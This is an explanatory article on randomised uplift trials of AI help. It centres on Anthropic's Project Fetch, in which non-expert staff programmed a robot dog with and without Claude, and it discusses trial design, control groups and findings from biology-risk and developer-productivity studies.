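# Uplift trials of AI help for non-experts programming robots and other hardware

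## What an uplift trial measures

An uplift trial measures how much an AI model helps people do a task. Researchers give some participants access to the model, withhold it from the others, and compare the two groups' results. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run such trials or were running them. Biology was the most common subject, and other trials covered software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine and the social sciences.

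The method also suits physical machines. Robots run on code, much as websites do, so a language model that writes code might let someone with no training in robotics make a robot do useful work. *Project Fetch* (2025), from the AI developer Anthropic, tested this idea in a single day with eight of the company's employees and two robot dogs. The eight were non-experts, or novices, in that they had no training in the domain tested, robotics, although they knew a good deal about software.

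### One person, two outcomes

Uplift is the difference in task performance that access to an AI model causes, compared with a stated alternative such as internet search alone. For a single participant it is a subtraction:

uplift = Y(with model) − Y(without model)

Y is the outcome the researchers record, such as the number of tasks a participant finishes in a day. Both terms refer to the same person facing the same task in the same circumstances, so nobody can observe both. A participant who has used a model to get a robot to respond cannot then do it for the first time without one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for people who design or review these trials, defines a "treatment effect" in the same way and also concludes that researchers have to estimate it from comparison groups.

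A trial therefore works with averages. The participants with the model form the assisted arm, those without it form the control arm, and the estimate is:

estimated uplift = mean Y in the assisted arm − mean Y in the control arm

This is a fair estimate of the average individual difference only if the control arm shows what the assisted arm would have done without the model. If participants chose their own arm, the more confident programmers might all choose the model, and they would have done better even without it. Random assignment makes a participant's arm independent of their traits, so averaged over many possible draws, each arm has the same mix of skill, patience and previous experience.

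Randomisation removes systematic bias, but any single assignment can still produce uneven arms by chance, and only more participants reduce that effect. Suppose one participant is a hobbyist who would finish two more tasks than anyone else. In an arm of four people, she raises the mean by half a task even if the model gives no help. In an arm of fifty, she raises it by 0.04.

The calculation also assumes that the model stays the same during the trial and that one participant's access does not change another's result. The second assumption is less plausible for teams, because members share what they learn. The 2026 guidelines warn that treating teammates as independent observations overstates the precision of the analysis. Some people with access to a model ignore it, so a plain comparison of the arms measures the effect of offering the model, which may be smaller than its effect on those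 who use it.

An uplift figure doesn't mean much until the researchers say what they compared the AI with. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed gave the example of Copilot, an AI coding assistant: programmers already had autocomplete, so a trial of Copilot measures what it adds to autocomplete. The starting point of the task matters too. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the help a model gives in making a new plan and the help it gives in revising an existing one, and estimates the two with different comparisons.

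Researchers judge a trial by several kinds of validity, three of which come up often in this subject. Construct validity is how well a trial measures what it claims to measure. A count of lines of code, for instance, would be a poor measure of skill with robots. Internal validity is the extent to which access to the model, rather than some other difference between the groups, caused the gap in results. External validity is how well the result holds for other people, tasks and settings.

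### Origins in biological-risk research

Randomised trials come from medicine. Two studies of biological risk from early 2024 strongly influenced their use in assessing dangerous capabilities in language models. Both studies measured a model's help against a baseline of internet access.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an exercise at the research institute RAND with models from the summer of 2023. Teams of three played attackers and had seven weeks to write a plan. RAND randomly assigned each team either the internet alone or the internet plus one of two language models, and experts then scored the plans for feasibility on a 9-point scale. The main comparison covered 12 of the 15 teams, eight with a model and four without. The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52. The difference of 0.22 points had a p-value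 of 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time.

The four internet-only cells scored from 2.99 to 4.32, a range about six times the gap between the arms. Some of this variation arose because the scenarios differed in difficulty. Mouton and colleagues still thought that a team's make-up probably mattered much more than access to a model, which is a reason to be cautious about any trial with few teams.

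OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested individuals instead of teams. The company recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students and randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 in addition to the internet. Graders scored each answer out of 10 without knowing whether the participant had GPT-4. Mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. The experts with GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse risky questions, so their larger gain may reflect the version as much as their expertise.

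Neither study proves that the models gave no help. OpenAI acknowledged that 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects, and Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that neither study was conclusive. Both tested models that are now several generations old. Their lasting contribution is their design, which combined random assignment, a control group with the ordinary tools of the day, and graded results.

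### Benchmark scores, autonomy and impressions

Benchmark scores are the evidence most often mistaken for uplift. A benchmark records how well a model does by itself on a fixed set of questions or tasks. It has no human participants to randomise, and the 2026 guidelines point out that a high score does not imply that the model's users will do better at real work. For example, a model may have a good answer about a sensor that a novice never thinks to ask for. A benchmark can also understate how much a model helps, because users rephrase their questions, catch mistakes and follow up, and so get more out of the model than a fixed test does. OpenAI gave this as its reason for using human participants. Gupta and colleagues similarly caution that a model's ability to produce harmful material does not establish that a user gained anything over public sources.

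Autonomy means that a model completes a task with no human contribution beyond setup and approvals. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), a follow-up to the report on the robot-dog trial with the same main title, says that before the trial, Anthropic's researchers checked whether their model could do the tasks entirely on its own. Anthropic tested this again in 2026 with a newer model. A researcher mainly connected the laptop, entered the opening prompt and approved commands, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Makes 'Fetch' Happen As New Claude Models Beat Human Teams*. This kind of test compares a model with people, whereas an uplift trial compares people who have a model with people who don't. The results can differ, because a model that always gets stuck halfway fails on its own but may help a great deal if a person can get it past the obstacle.

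Anthropic says that "uplift often precedes autonomy", and cites programmers, who first asked models to debug fragments of code and later handed them whole tasks. This is a reasonable forecast, but the uplift figure does not measure whether autonomy will follow.

A user's belief that AI helped them is even weaker evidence. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared developers' beliefs with their measured speed in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers worked through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers predicted that the tools would cut their time by 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers still believed that it had sped them up. These were experienced programmers using the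 tools of early 2025, so the slowdown is little evidence about novices using current models. But if professionals can be wrong about the direction of the effect in their own field, a beginner's testimony cannot replace a control arm. There was a smaller example in the RAND exercise, where the members of one cell said that they had got the information they needed from their model, but their plan scored lowest of the 12.

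### The dispute over the word

The METR result also shows why some researchers dislike the term. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer, because not all such studies find that AI improves performance, but they keep it because the field has settled on it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as a primary term. It argues that the word presupposes a direction, which "treatment effect" does not, and that researchers who treat improvement as the normal result will let that assumption shape how they design, analyse and report their studies.

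The word "uplift" can lead researchers to test only for improvement. OpenAI's biology study, for example, used one-sided statistical tests, which can detect a significant improvement but not a significant decline. That was a defensible choice for a company worried about misuse.

Another problem, according to the guidelines, is that organisations mean different things by "uplift". Some writers use it for any gain in human performance, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors. The guidelines add that OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, means changes from one model version to the next. But in the 2024 biology study, OpenAI plainly meant the performance of people. Most of the confusion disappears if uplift is defined as a quantity that can be positive, zero or negative. By that definition, RAND measured an uplift of −0.22 points, with a great deal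 of uncertainty. Anthropic's definition also allows for this, since it includes the phrase "(if any)" when describing the advantage that AI provides.

### What programming a robot involves

Physical programming means writing software that reads a machine's sensors and controls its actions. A commercial robot dog comes already able to walk, and its owner can steer it with a handheld controller. The programmer writes code that replaces the controller and eventually lets the robot operate without a person steering it.

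The first step is to connect a laptop to the robot's onboard computer, over a cable or a wireless network, and exchange messages in a form that the robot accepts. This can be difficult. Anthropic found several ways to connect to its robot and a lot of online information about them, not all of it accurate.

Next, the program needs data from the sensors. A camera supplies a stream of images. Lidar measures distances by reflecting laser light off the surrounding surfaces, which produces a set of points that trace them. The program has to receive and decode both kinds of data quickly enough for them to be useful.

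Movement commands go in the other direction, and usually consist of just a forward speed, a turning rate and a duration. A robot told to walk at one metre per second for five seconds will try to cover five metres even if there is a table in the way. Engineers call this open-loop control, because nothing the robot senses along the way changes the command.

To do better, the program needs the positions of the robot and its target. Localisation tracks the robot's position relative to where it has been. Small errors add up, so an estimate based only on counting the robot's steps gradually becomes less accurate. Object detection locates the target in the camera image, perhaps by its colour or with a trained image-recognition model.

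The last step is to close the loop between sensing and acting. The program finds the ball in the image, turns the robot slightly if the ball is on the left, moves it forward a little, and repeats until the robot reaches the ball. This can still fail when each part works on its own, for instance if images arrive late and the robot reacts to where the ball used to be. Once the loop works, roboticists call the robot autonomous because nobody is steering it. This differs from the autonomy of an AI model, which depends on who wrote the program.

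One advantage of these steps for an uplift trial is that observers can see whether a team has completed them. They can check whether the laptop shows an image from the robot's camera and whether the ball comes back, whereas the biology studies of 2024 relied on experts to grade written answers. However, the steps depend on one another. A team that cannot connect never gets to try using the camera, so a model's help with the first obstacle can affect the results for every later step.

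None of this includes low-level motor control. When a program tells a robot dog to walk forward, the manufacturer's software adjusts each leg joint many times a second to carry out the command and keep the robot upright. Designing that software takes knowledge of mechanics and control theory, or long training runs in simulation. In a separate Anthropic evaluation closer to this kind of work, Claude must train a machine-learning model that could control a four-legged robot. The company reported in 2025 that Claude could not yet do this truly autonomously. A novice who gets a robot dog to fetch a ball has learned to use the walking software but could not necessarily write it. Anthropic also distinguishes controlling existing hardware from designing, building and improving new hardware, which Project Fetch did not test.

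## Project Fetch: eight non-experts and a robot dog

Anthropic held Project Fetch in a warehouse in August 2025 and published its report that November. The participants were eight of the company's own researchers and engineers, none of whom had much experience with robots. Anthropic disclosed that a couple of them had entered Lego robotics competitions in high school, and accepted that this might slightly distort the results. The organisers randomly assigned four people to work with Claude, the company's AI model, and the other four to work without it. Each team had one day to get its robot dog to fetch a beach ball.

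Everyone on the assisted team, which Anthropic calls "Team Claude", had their own instance of Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time. The control team, "Team Claude-less", had the internet and what its members already knew. The trial therefore measured what a model adds to internet search, as the 2024 biology studies had.

The robot was an off-the-shelf quadruped. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a report on later tests at Anthropic, identifies it as a Unitree Go2, which has 12 motorised joints.

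### Why Anthropic chose this task

Anthropic ran Project Fetch to learn how a model that works on computers might affect the physical world. It did not claim that robotic fetch had any economic value. In an earlier experiment, Project Vend, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, but people did the physical work, and the next step was to have robots do it instead.

Anthropic got the idea of using a four-legged robot from an existing evaluation in which Claude must train a model to control one. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which reports the models' test results, lists "quadruped reinforcement learning" in a set of AI research tasks. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, rewarding it for doing well. The same set includes training a language model and writing a compiler, so the test has more to do with Claude's ability as a machine-learning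 researcher than with robots. Claude could not do the quadruped task alone, and Anthropic thought this made the subject suitable for a trial in which people worked with the model. Later models also had plenty of room to improve, which would make the trial worth repeating.

The connection between the two is loose, since nobody in Project Fetch had to train a walking controller. As a more direct check, Anthropic gave Opus 4.1 the trial's tasks before the event, without any human help. Anthropic reported that the model could not do them and got stuck at the preliminary step of connecting to the robot.

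The trial was limited to a day because Anthropic found it hard to take its staff away from their work for longer. The task had to fill that day but still be feasible. If it were so easy that both teams finished early, or so hard that neither made progress, the trial would show no difference even if the model helped. Fetching a ball could be made harder in steps, and the hardest version was likely to be too difficult for at least one of the teams.

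### Three stages, eight tasks

In stage one, each team used the manufacturer's controller to steer the dog and bring the ball back to a patch of fake grass. This gave the participants a feel for the machine. Anthropic expected no uplift here, because there was nothing to program.

In stage two, the teams put the controllers away. They had to connect their own computers to the dog and get data from its video camera and lidar. They then had to write a program that let a person steer the dog, and use it to bring the ball back. Anthropic thought Claude might start to give an advantage at this point.

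In stage three, the teams had to program the dog to find and fetch the ball without a person steering it. They had to track the dog's position as it moved, detect the ball, and combine these parts into a working program. Anthropic again expected Claude to help.

Counted separately, these steps make eight tasks. The assisted team completed seven and the control team completed six.

| Stage | Task | Assisted team | Control team |
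|---|---|---|---|
| One | Fetch the ball with the manufacturer's controller | Done, faster | Done |
| Two | Connect to the video camera | Done, faster | Done, after a hint |
| Two | Connect to the lidar | Done, faster | Done, near the end of the day |
| Two | Write a control program | Done | Done, faster |
| Two | Fetch the ball with that program | Done | Done |
| Three | Track the dog's position | Done | Done, faster |
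| Three | Detect the ball | Done | Not done |
| Three | Fetch the ball autonomously | Not done | Not done |

The assisted team did not use Claude in stage one, so its faster time there had nothing to do with the model. The robots came with only one standalone controller, which the assisted team happened to get, while the control team had to download a phone app. However, *Can AI Program a Robot Dog?*, an unsigned web article that appears to derive from Anthropic's video of the event, gives stage-one times of about seven and ten minutes and presents the difference as a benefit of having an AI assistant.

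The organisers timed the tasks with stopwatches. Both teams completed four of the programming tasks: connecting to the camera, connecting to the lidar, writing a control program and tracking the dog's position. Anthropic later published total times of 181 minutes for the assisted team and 361 minutes for the control team, the basis for its statement that the team with Claude took about half the time. The assisted team spent another 83 minutes detecting the ball, which the control team did not manage.

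The assisted team took half as long as the control team over the four tasks combined, but it was not faster at all of them. It saved more than three hours on connecting to the camera and the lidar. The control team was faster at the other two tasks, the control program and the position tracking, which reduced the assisted team's overall lead to three hours.

### The difficulty of connecting

Connecting a laptop to the robot was the hardest part of the day for the control team. Incorrect claims online led the team to reject the easiest method too early. It then spent a long time on methods that did not work, and it still had no connection when it stopped for lunch.

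The assisted team faced the same confusing information, but it could try the different methods more efficiently and avoided some of the false claims. Anthropic does not say exactly how Claude helped. A likely explanation is that each method needs its own software and a few lines of code, and a failed attempt often gives little indication of what went wrong. A model that quickly writes the code for each new attempt reduces the time lost on wrong guesses.

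A near miss made the gap between the teams obvious. While the control team was at its table trying to connect to its dog, the assisted team was already moving its own with a program that Claude had largely written. The assisted team gave its dog an open-loop command to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, although the control team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone. Anthropic attributes the mistake to the team members' arithmetic, not to the model.

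Eventually the organisers gave the control team a hint about the connection. This probably made the rest of the day more informative, since without a connection the team might have completed only stage one. But it also means that the control team's results don't purely reflect what people can do with the internet and their own knowledge. The hint presumably reduced the measured difference between the teams, which complicates calculating the uplift from these figures.

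The control team took even longer to connect to the lidar. Once it had images from the camera, the team moved on to stage three while one member worked on the lidar. That person succeeded only near the end of the day. Until then, the team had at most three people for everything else, so the connection problem probably also slowed its work on detecting the ball.

Opus 4.1 had also failed to connect when it worked alone. The control team, which did not have the model, could not connect without a hint, but the four people who had the model succeeded. A test of the model alone would have missed its help with connecting. It is less clear what the people contributed. They may have noticed when the model was repeating itself, checked a cable, or insisted on trying something else. Anthropic's report does not distinguish between these possibilities.

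The result also differs from METR's trial with experienced programmers, who took longer when they were allowed to use AI. Those programmers worked on projects they knew well, so they had less to learn from the tools. In Project Fetch, none of the participants knew the robot, and AI helped most where they knew least. Two trials with such different tasks cannot prove that models help most with unfamiliar equipment, but they are consistent with it.

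Anthropic concluded that connecting to hardware and understanding it is surprisingly difficult for both people and AI, and that it should keep tracking Claude's advantage there. Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, also considers this step important. In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), a general essay on language models and robots, he argues that adding AI to a robot currently takes deliberate and substantial engineering. If language models become competent at operating robots, he writes, any robot with an internet connection becomes a potential tool for them. It would only need software that gives the model access to its sensors and motors.

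Isola also says that language models still take a long time between commands and may be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most where safety is at stake. Delay was less of a problem in Project Fetch because the model mainly helped write programs, and a finished program can run without waiting for the model before each step.

### Where the control team was faster

Once the control team had its video connection, it took less time than the assisted team to write a program for steering the dog, but its program was not as good. The assisted team's program gave the operator a live video stream from the dog's point of view, while the control team's operator had to work from still images that arrived intermittently.

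An operator with a live stream can see the ball start to roll away and correct the dog's course at once. With only occasional stills, the operator has to move the dog and wait for a picture, and by then the ball may have moved. Anthropic described the control team's version as much more unwieldy. Both programs counted as a completed task, so the task count does not reflect how much better one of them was. Scoring differences in quality is a general problem for trials of this kind.

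The assisted team wrote the better program but may have learned less in doing so. Participants on both teams guessed that the control team would do better in a quiz on the software library they had used. Anthropic reports no such quiz, and the METR trial showed that people can misjudge what AI does for them. Still, the guess is plausible, because the control team had to work through the library themselves, while the assisted team could use code without understanding all of it. This might matter to a company that wants its staff to maintain the robot next year, but hardly to one that only wants it working by the evening.

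The control team was also faster at localisation, mostly because the assisted team abandoned an approach that nearly worked. The assisted team's members tried several approaches in parallel, and one member had almost solved the problem in about the time the control team needed to finish. The only error was that the coordinates on the plot were flipped. Instead of correcting this, the team switched to another member's completely different approach. When that failed, they returned to the first approach and fixed the error.

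The assisted team wrote about nine times as much code as the control team (10,309 lines compared with 1,136). Some of the additional code went into the better steering program and into detecting the ball, but some was arguably a distraction. For example, one member built a second controller that worked but that the task did not require. It took instructions in ordinary language, such as to walk backward or do push-ups, while the team's main controller used the keys of a laptop.

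Anthropic calls these detours "side quests" and has mixed feelings about them. A model makes it easy to try many ideas at once, and this exploration can lead to something new, but it can also slow a team down in a race against the clock. With only one assisted team, it is impossible to know whether the detours came from the model or from the temperament of the four people who used it. The line count is therefore weak evidence of either higher or lower productivity.

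The assisted team also had trouble detecting its beach ball. The organisers had arbitrarily given the team a green ball, so it trained an algorithm to recognise green balls, which worked well in tests. But the organisers then placed the ball on green fake grass, and at first the dog could not find it. Anthropic blames the team's members for defining the target too narrowly. This difficulty is typical of robotics, where a program that works in one setting can fail when the background changes.

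### The unfinished task

Neither team got its robot dog to retrieve the ball autonomously, and only the assisted team got close. By the end of the day, that team's dog could find the ball, walk toward it and move it around without a person steering, but could not control the ball well enough to bring it back.

The last step was hard because the dog moved the ball by nudging it, and a beach ball is light and rolls off course easily. When people steered the dog by hand, they could see that the ball had gone the wrong way, relate this to their last command, and adjust the next one. Anthropic notes that people are good at this kind of closed-loop control after a few mistakes. A program needs explicit instructions to locate the ball, work out which side to approach from, and push gently enough that the ball does not roll away. The assisted team had built the parts of such a program but had not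 got them to work together precisely enough.

It is unclear how much longer the team would have needed. *Can AI Program a Robot Dog?* estimates perhaps an hour and a half, but Anthropic's written reports contain no such estimate. The task was possible with this robot, because an Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience than the eight volunteers later programmed a dog to fetch the ball autonomously. This suggests that the team lacked either time or skill, but does not show which. A longer trial could have settled this, and would also have shown whether the control team could catch up once it had solved its connection problems.

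### Mood and conversation

The organisers noticed that the assisted team seemed much happier. To check this impression, they analysed audio of both teams from the filming of the event. Claude wrote the analysis program, which used a common method from psychology. The program compared transcripts with lists of words to calculate what share of the words expressed, for instance, negative emotion. It also estimated how often each team asked questions.

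The control team used more negative language throughout (p = 0.0017, Cohen's d = 2.16). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the values vary. Researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. The test Anthropic used cannot produce a p-value as low as 0.0017 from a comparison of four people with four others, so the analysis must have counted smaller units, such as stretches of conversation.

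Net emotion, the share of positive words minus the share of negative ones, did not differ significantly between the teams (p = 0.27). Anthropic's explanation is that the control team was excited when things finally worked and took some delight in the dog's built-in tricks, including dancing and backflips, while the assisted team became frustrated near the end when it realised it would run out of time. The claim that the people with Claude were happier overall therefore rests mainly on the organisers' impressions.

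There is good evidence that the control team was more negative than the other team, but the cause is uncertain. The control team had a frustrating morning without a connection, and the other team's robot nearly ran into them. The method may also explain some of the difference, because people fixing faulty code often use words such as "wrong" and "error", which a list of negative words may count as emotion.

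The control team also expressed confusion at twice the rate of the assisted team, which fits with its struggle to connect to the robot. Its members asked 44% more questions, and Anthropic suggests they may have been more engaged with each other. They appeared to discuss strategy in more depth and consult one another more often, while each member of the assisted team worked mainly with their own instance of Claude after some initial discussion.

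A simpler explanation for the questions is that the assisted team could also ask Claude, and typed questions don't appear in an audio recording. That team may have asked just as many questions in total, or more. The figure shows that its members asked each other fewer questions, but it does not show that they were less curious or less involved in the work.

Anthropic does not think this way of working is inevitable. It describes the assisted team as effectively a team of eight: four people and four instances of the model. Each instance helped one person and did nothing to coordinate the group. Anthropic says that if Claude had known more about the overall task, it might have helped divide up the work and prompted members to talk when they needed to. This could have prevented the detour over the flipped coordinates. In a trial of a model designed for teams, members might talk to each other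 differently, and the uplift might also be different.

### Limitations that Anthropic acknowledges

The trial was a single experiment with two teams, which Anthropic calls an obviously small sample. Chance could have put someone unusually good at setting up networks on the assisted team, for example, which would have helped with connecting to the robot, the step that decided the result. The strongest evidence against an explanation like this is that Opus 4.1 and the control team both got stuck at the connection, which suggests that it was difficult in general and not only for the people on the control team.

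The trial also lasted only one day, and Anthropic describes the tasks as academically interesting but practically trivial. A day is long enough to measure how quickly people get started with a new machine, but too short to show whether the assisted team's larger codebase would have become a burden or whether the control team's slower start would have helped it later. The trial did not test whether Claude could do robotics work from start to finish by itself. Anthropic regarded it as a first step toward such a test, and in 2026 it gave most of the same tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, without a human team.

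The most unusual limitation is that the participants, all volunteers from Anthropic, used Claude every day. Each member of the control team remarked on how strange it felt to lose it. Some felt they had become worse at writing code themselves, although Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had come out only six months earlier. The control team had therefore just lost a familiar tool, which made it different from a group that had never had one.

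Anthropic expects that a trial with people less familiar with AI would find a smaller gap. The assisted team would do worse because they would need time to learn to use the model, and the control team would do better because people who had never relied on a model would be less disoriented without it. Both reasons are plausible, but the participants in Project Fetch were also experienced with code. People who cannot program at all might make no progress without a model, which could make the gap larger.

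## Choosing the participants, the comparison group and the tasks

Anthropic expected people with less experience of AI to show a smaller gap than its own staff did. A trial's result therefore depends partly on decisions the organisers make before it starts. Paskov and colleagues asked their 16 interviewees about these decisions and sorted the answers into nine challenges. The table lists the challenges in the order a research team meets them, with a main remedy for each.

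| Stage | Challenge | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A trial covers only some ways of doing a task | Shared libraries of tasks |
| Design | The right control condition is not obvious | Conventions for what the control arm may use |
| Recruitment | The right participants are scarce or expensive | Natural experiments, such as phased product launches |
| Recruitment | Participants differ in their skill with AI | Measuring that skill, and training people |
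| Running the trial | The model changes during the study | Access to a fixed version |
| Running the trial | AI help reaches the control arm | Monitoring, separation and technical blocks |
| Running the trial | Expectations about AI affect performance | Graders who do not know a participant's arm |
| Reporting | Secrecy limits what researchers publish | Fuller reports for selected readers |
| Reporting | Results are hard to compare across models and years | Explicit baselines and repeatable tasks |

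Most of these problems have precedents in medical or economic trials. Paskov and colleagues consider only the problem of the model changing to be specific to language models. They describe the remedies as early attempts that still need to be tested. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the list may miss difficulties that arise inside such companies, and Project Fetch took place at one.

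### Tasks that can show a difference

No trial can cover every way of using a robot. Project Fetch used an off-the-shelf robot dog, its maker's walking software and a ball. One of the practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that researchers have to restrict the possible routes to study anything, but that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on others. A model that didn't help novices with a robot dog might still help them program a drone or a robot arm.

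A shared library of tasks would reduce this problem, because several organisations could contribute to it and split the cost. A robotics library might contain the same steps (connect, read a sensor, move, close the loop) for a wheeled robot, an arm and a small drone. Researchers could then check whether help with connecting matters for robots in general or only for one machine that is hard to connect to. One practitioner also suggested asking experts before the trial how well a task represents the real activity and what each result would imply, and recording their answers.

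The task also has to be the right difficulty. A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that almost nobody in either arm can do it, and a ceiling effect when it is so easy that almost everybody can. Suppose a task takes novices about three hours with a model and six hours without one. In a two-hour session nobody finishes, and in an eight-hour session nearly everyone does. If the researchers only count completed tasks, they would measure about zero uplift in both of these sessions but a large uplift in a session of four or five hours.

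In Project Fetch, both teams completed six of the eight tasks and neither completed the last, so detecting the ball was the only task that just one team completed. Most of the other evidence came from how long the teams took.

Researchers rarely know in advance how long novices will take to finish a task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a pilot with people who will not take part in the main trial, partly to look for floor and ceiling effects. One of the practitioners suggested using AI agents as cheap additional pilot participants. Anthropic did something similar when it gave the Project Fetch tasks to Opus 4.1 alone. If a model can finish every task alone, the assisted arm will probably reach the ceiling whatever its members contribute. A newer Claude model did most of the Project Fetch tasks without a team in 2026, so those tasks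 may now be too easy for an assisted arm.

A trial can avoid a ceiling by choosing an outcome with no natural maximum. *Cyborg evals*, an online essay about testing people and AI models together, recommends tasks with a wide range of ordered outcomes, such as how much money a model makes in a simulated business. A robotics trial could count how many balls the robot dog brings back in ten minutes. For teams that bring back none, the trial could measure how close the ball got to its destination.

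The later steps of a robot project depend on the connection, so participants who fail at it get the lowest score on all of those steps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI models, describes a related trade-off in laboratory studies. Researchers can study a whole process from end to end, or study one step in depth and give participants what they need for it.

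A robot trial could do some of both by scheduling help. For example, after two hours the organisers could give a working connection to anyone in either arm who still lacked one, and record that step as unfinished. This would be fairer than the improvised hint in Project Fetch, because the same rule would apply to everyone. The researchers would have to report the later results as measuring how much the model helps people who already have a connection.

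### What the control arm may use

Control conditions varied widely in the trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, from basic internet search or other non-AI tools to access to human experts. In a robot trial, a control group with internet search shows how much a model adds to what participants can learn from websites, while a control group that can phone a technician shows how the model compares with a knowledgeable colleague.

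McCaslin and colleagues point out that internet search is no longer free of AI, because search engines increasingly include it and people use it to write online content. Some researchers therefore try to limit the control group to the kind of online resources that existed in 2023, which is difficult because parts of the web have changed since then.

Software can hide some AI output from the control group. The registration of *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, a field experiment planned for early 2026 with about 1,500 people, describes a browser extension that hides Google's AI summaries from one group. A robot trial could use the same kind of extension in its control arm, though it would not hide tutorials written by a language model or forum answers copied from a chatbot.

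A stricter option is to give the control group a saved folder with the robot's manual, the documentation for its software library and a selection of forum posts. This would keep AI out almost completely. However, participants would no longer have to search for reliable instructions, which was the control team's main difficulty in Project Fetch, so the measured uplift would probably be smaller.

The choice of control can change the measured uplift a good deal. If novices complete three tasks with an AI-free web, four with today's web and six with an AI assistant, the uplift is three tasks over the AI-free web and two over today's web. Both figures are correct, but someone who wants to know what the assistant adds to the tools people already have needs the smaller one. A trial with three arms could produce both figures, though it would need more participants and more robots.

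The practitioners recommend stating which tool or way of working the model replaces, and agreeing on standard sets of control tools for common settings. A set for a robot trial might consist of a laptop, a plain code editor, the manufacturer's documentation and a search engine with its AI features hidden. Under the 2026 guidelines, the two arms should also have identical interfaces apart from the AI. An AI assistant's ability to run programs and read the error messages is part of the treatment, but a better camera display or a spare controller is not.

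### Who counts as a non-expert

Programming a robot requires software skills and some knowledge of robots, and a non-expert may lack either or both. A software engineer who is new to robots can install a library, read an error message and tell whether a program is running. Someone who cannot code has to learn all of this or rely on the model for it.

The uplift could differ greatly between these two people. A model may mainly save the engineer time, whereas the other person may finish nothing without it. But someone who cannot code may be unable to tell a faulty program from a loose cable, and so may benefit less from the model's answers. Coding assistants that test and correct their own programs should reduce this disadvantage, but measuring by how much would require a trial.

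An average over both groups can be misleading. Suppose a model raises the engineers' mean from six tasks to seven and the other group's mean from one to five. In a trial with equal numbers of each, the average uplift is 2.5 tasks, although the engineers gained one task and the other group gained four.

Under the 2026 guidelines, researchers should therefore define their population by its expertise in the domain and experience with AI, and measure both before they assign anyone to an arm. The guidelines also recommend stratified randomisation, in which researchers group participants with similar backgrounds and then randomise within each group. In a robot trial, a short coding exercise and a questionnaire about previous robotics projects would be enough to sort participants roughly. Stratifying would spread the engineers evenly across the arms and, if the groups are large enough, allow a separate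 estimate for each group.

McCaslin and colleagues ask researchers to state what they mean by "novice" in practice. They also caution against relying on a company's own employees, who may have more technical skill than the people a safety study is about and may help each other because they know each other. Both concerns apply to Project Fetch, whose participants were colleagues with software experience. Studies of weapons-related risks need stricter criteria because the people who pose those risks have different motives from volunteers.

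Cost often limits who can be recruited. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. People without robotics training are easier to find, and robots are usually scarcer than participants. A natural experiment can avoid some of the expense by using a difference in access that would have arisen anyway. For example, a college might introduce a coding assistant in half of its beginners' robotics classes this term and in the rest next term. The comparison would be fair if the timetable decided which classes went first, but not if the keenest teachers volunteered to go first.

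Skill with AI matters as well. Another interviewee expected a person who had never used generative AI to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. The practitioners McCaslin and colleagues consulted had often seen participants use AI less than researchers expected. Some participants did not realise that they could upload pictures of their experiments. Others relied on the model so much that they forgot they could search the web.

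Researchers can reduce these differences with a short course for everyone. McCaslin and colleagues suggest training both arms, because a course for the assisted arm alone might also teach those participants something about the subject. In a robot trial, the instructor could use an unrelated device, such as a programmable lamp, to show how to paste in an error message or send the model a photograph. But if the trial is meant to show what happens when ordinary beginners first get a model, a course would make the participants less representative.

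### People who will not work without AI

Control arms without AI are becoming harder to recruit. METR (2026) had this problem in the follow-up to its 2025 trial with experienced programmers. The new study began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and METR again randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers chose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI.

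Some developers refused to take part in METR's study, and one participant finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed, but it mainly blames developers' higher expectations of AI.

This makes the results hard to interpret. Developers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because the missing tasks and people are likely to be those AI helps most.

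A reanalysis of the data gives this some support. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. This suggests the direction of the bias, but not how much AI would have helped with the tasks developers held back, because the estimate covers only tasks they submitted.

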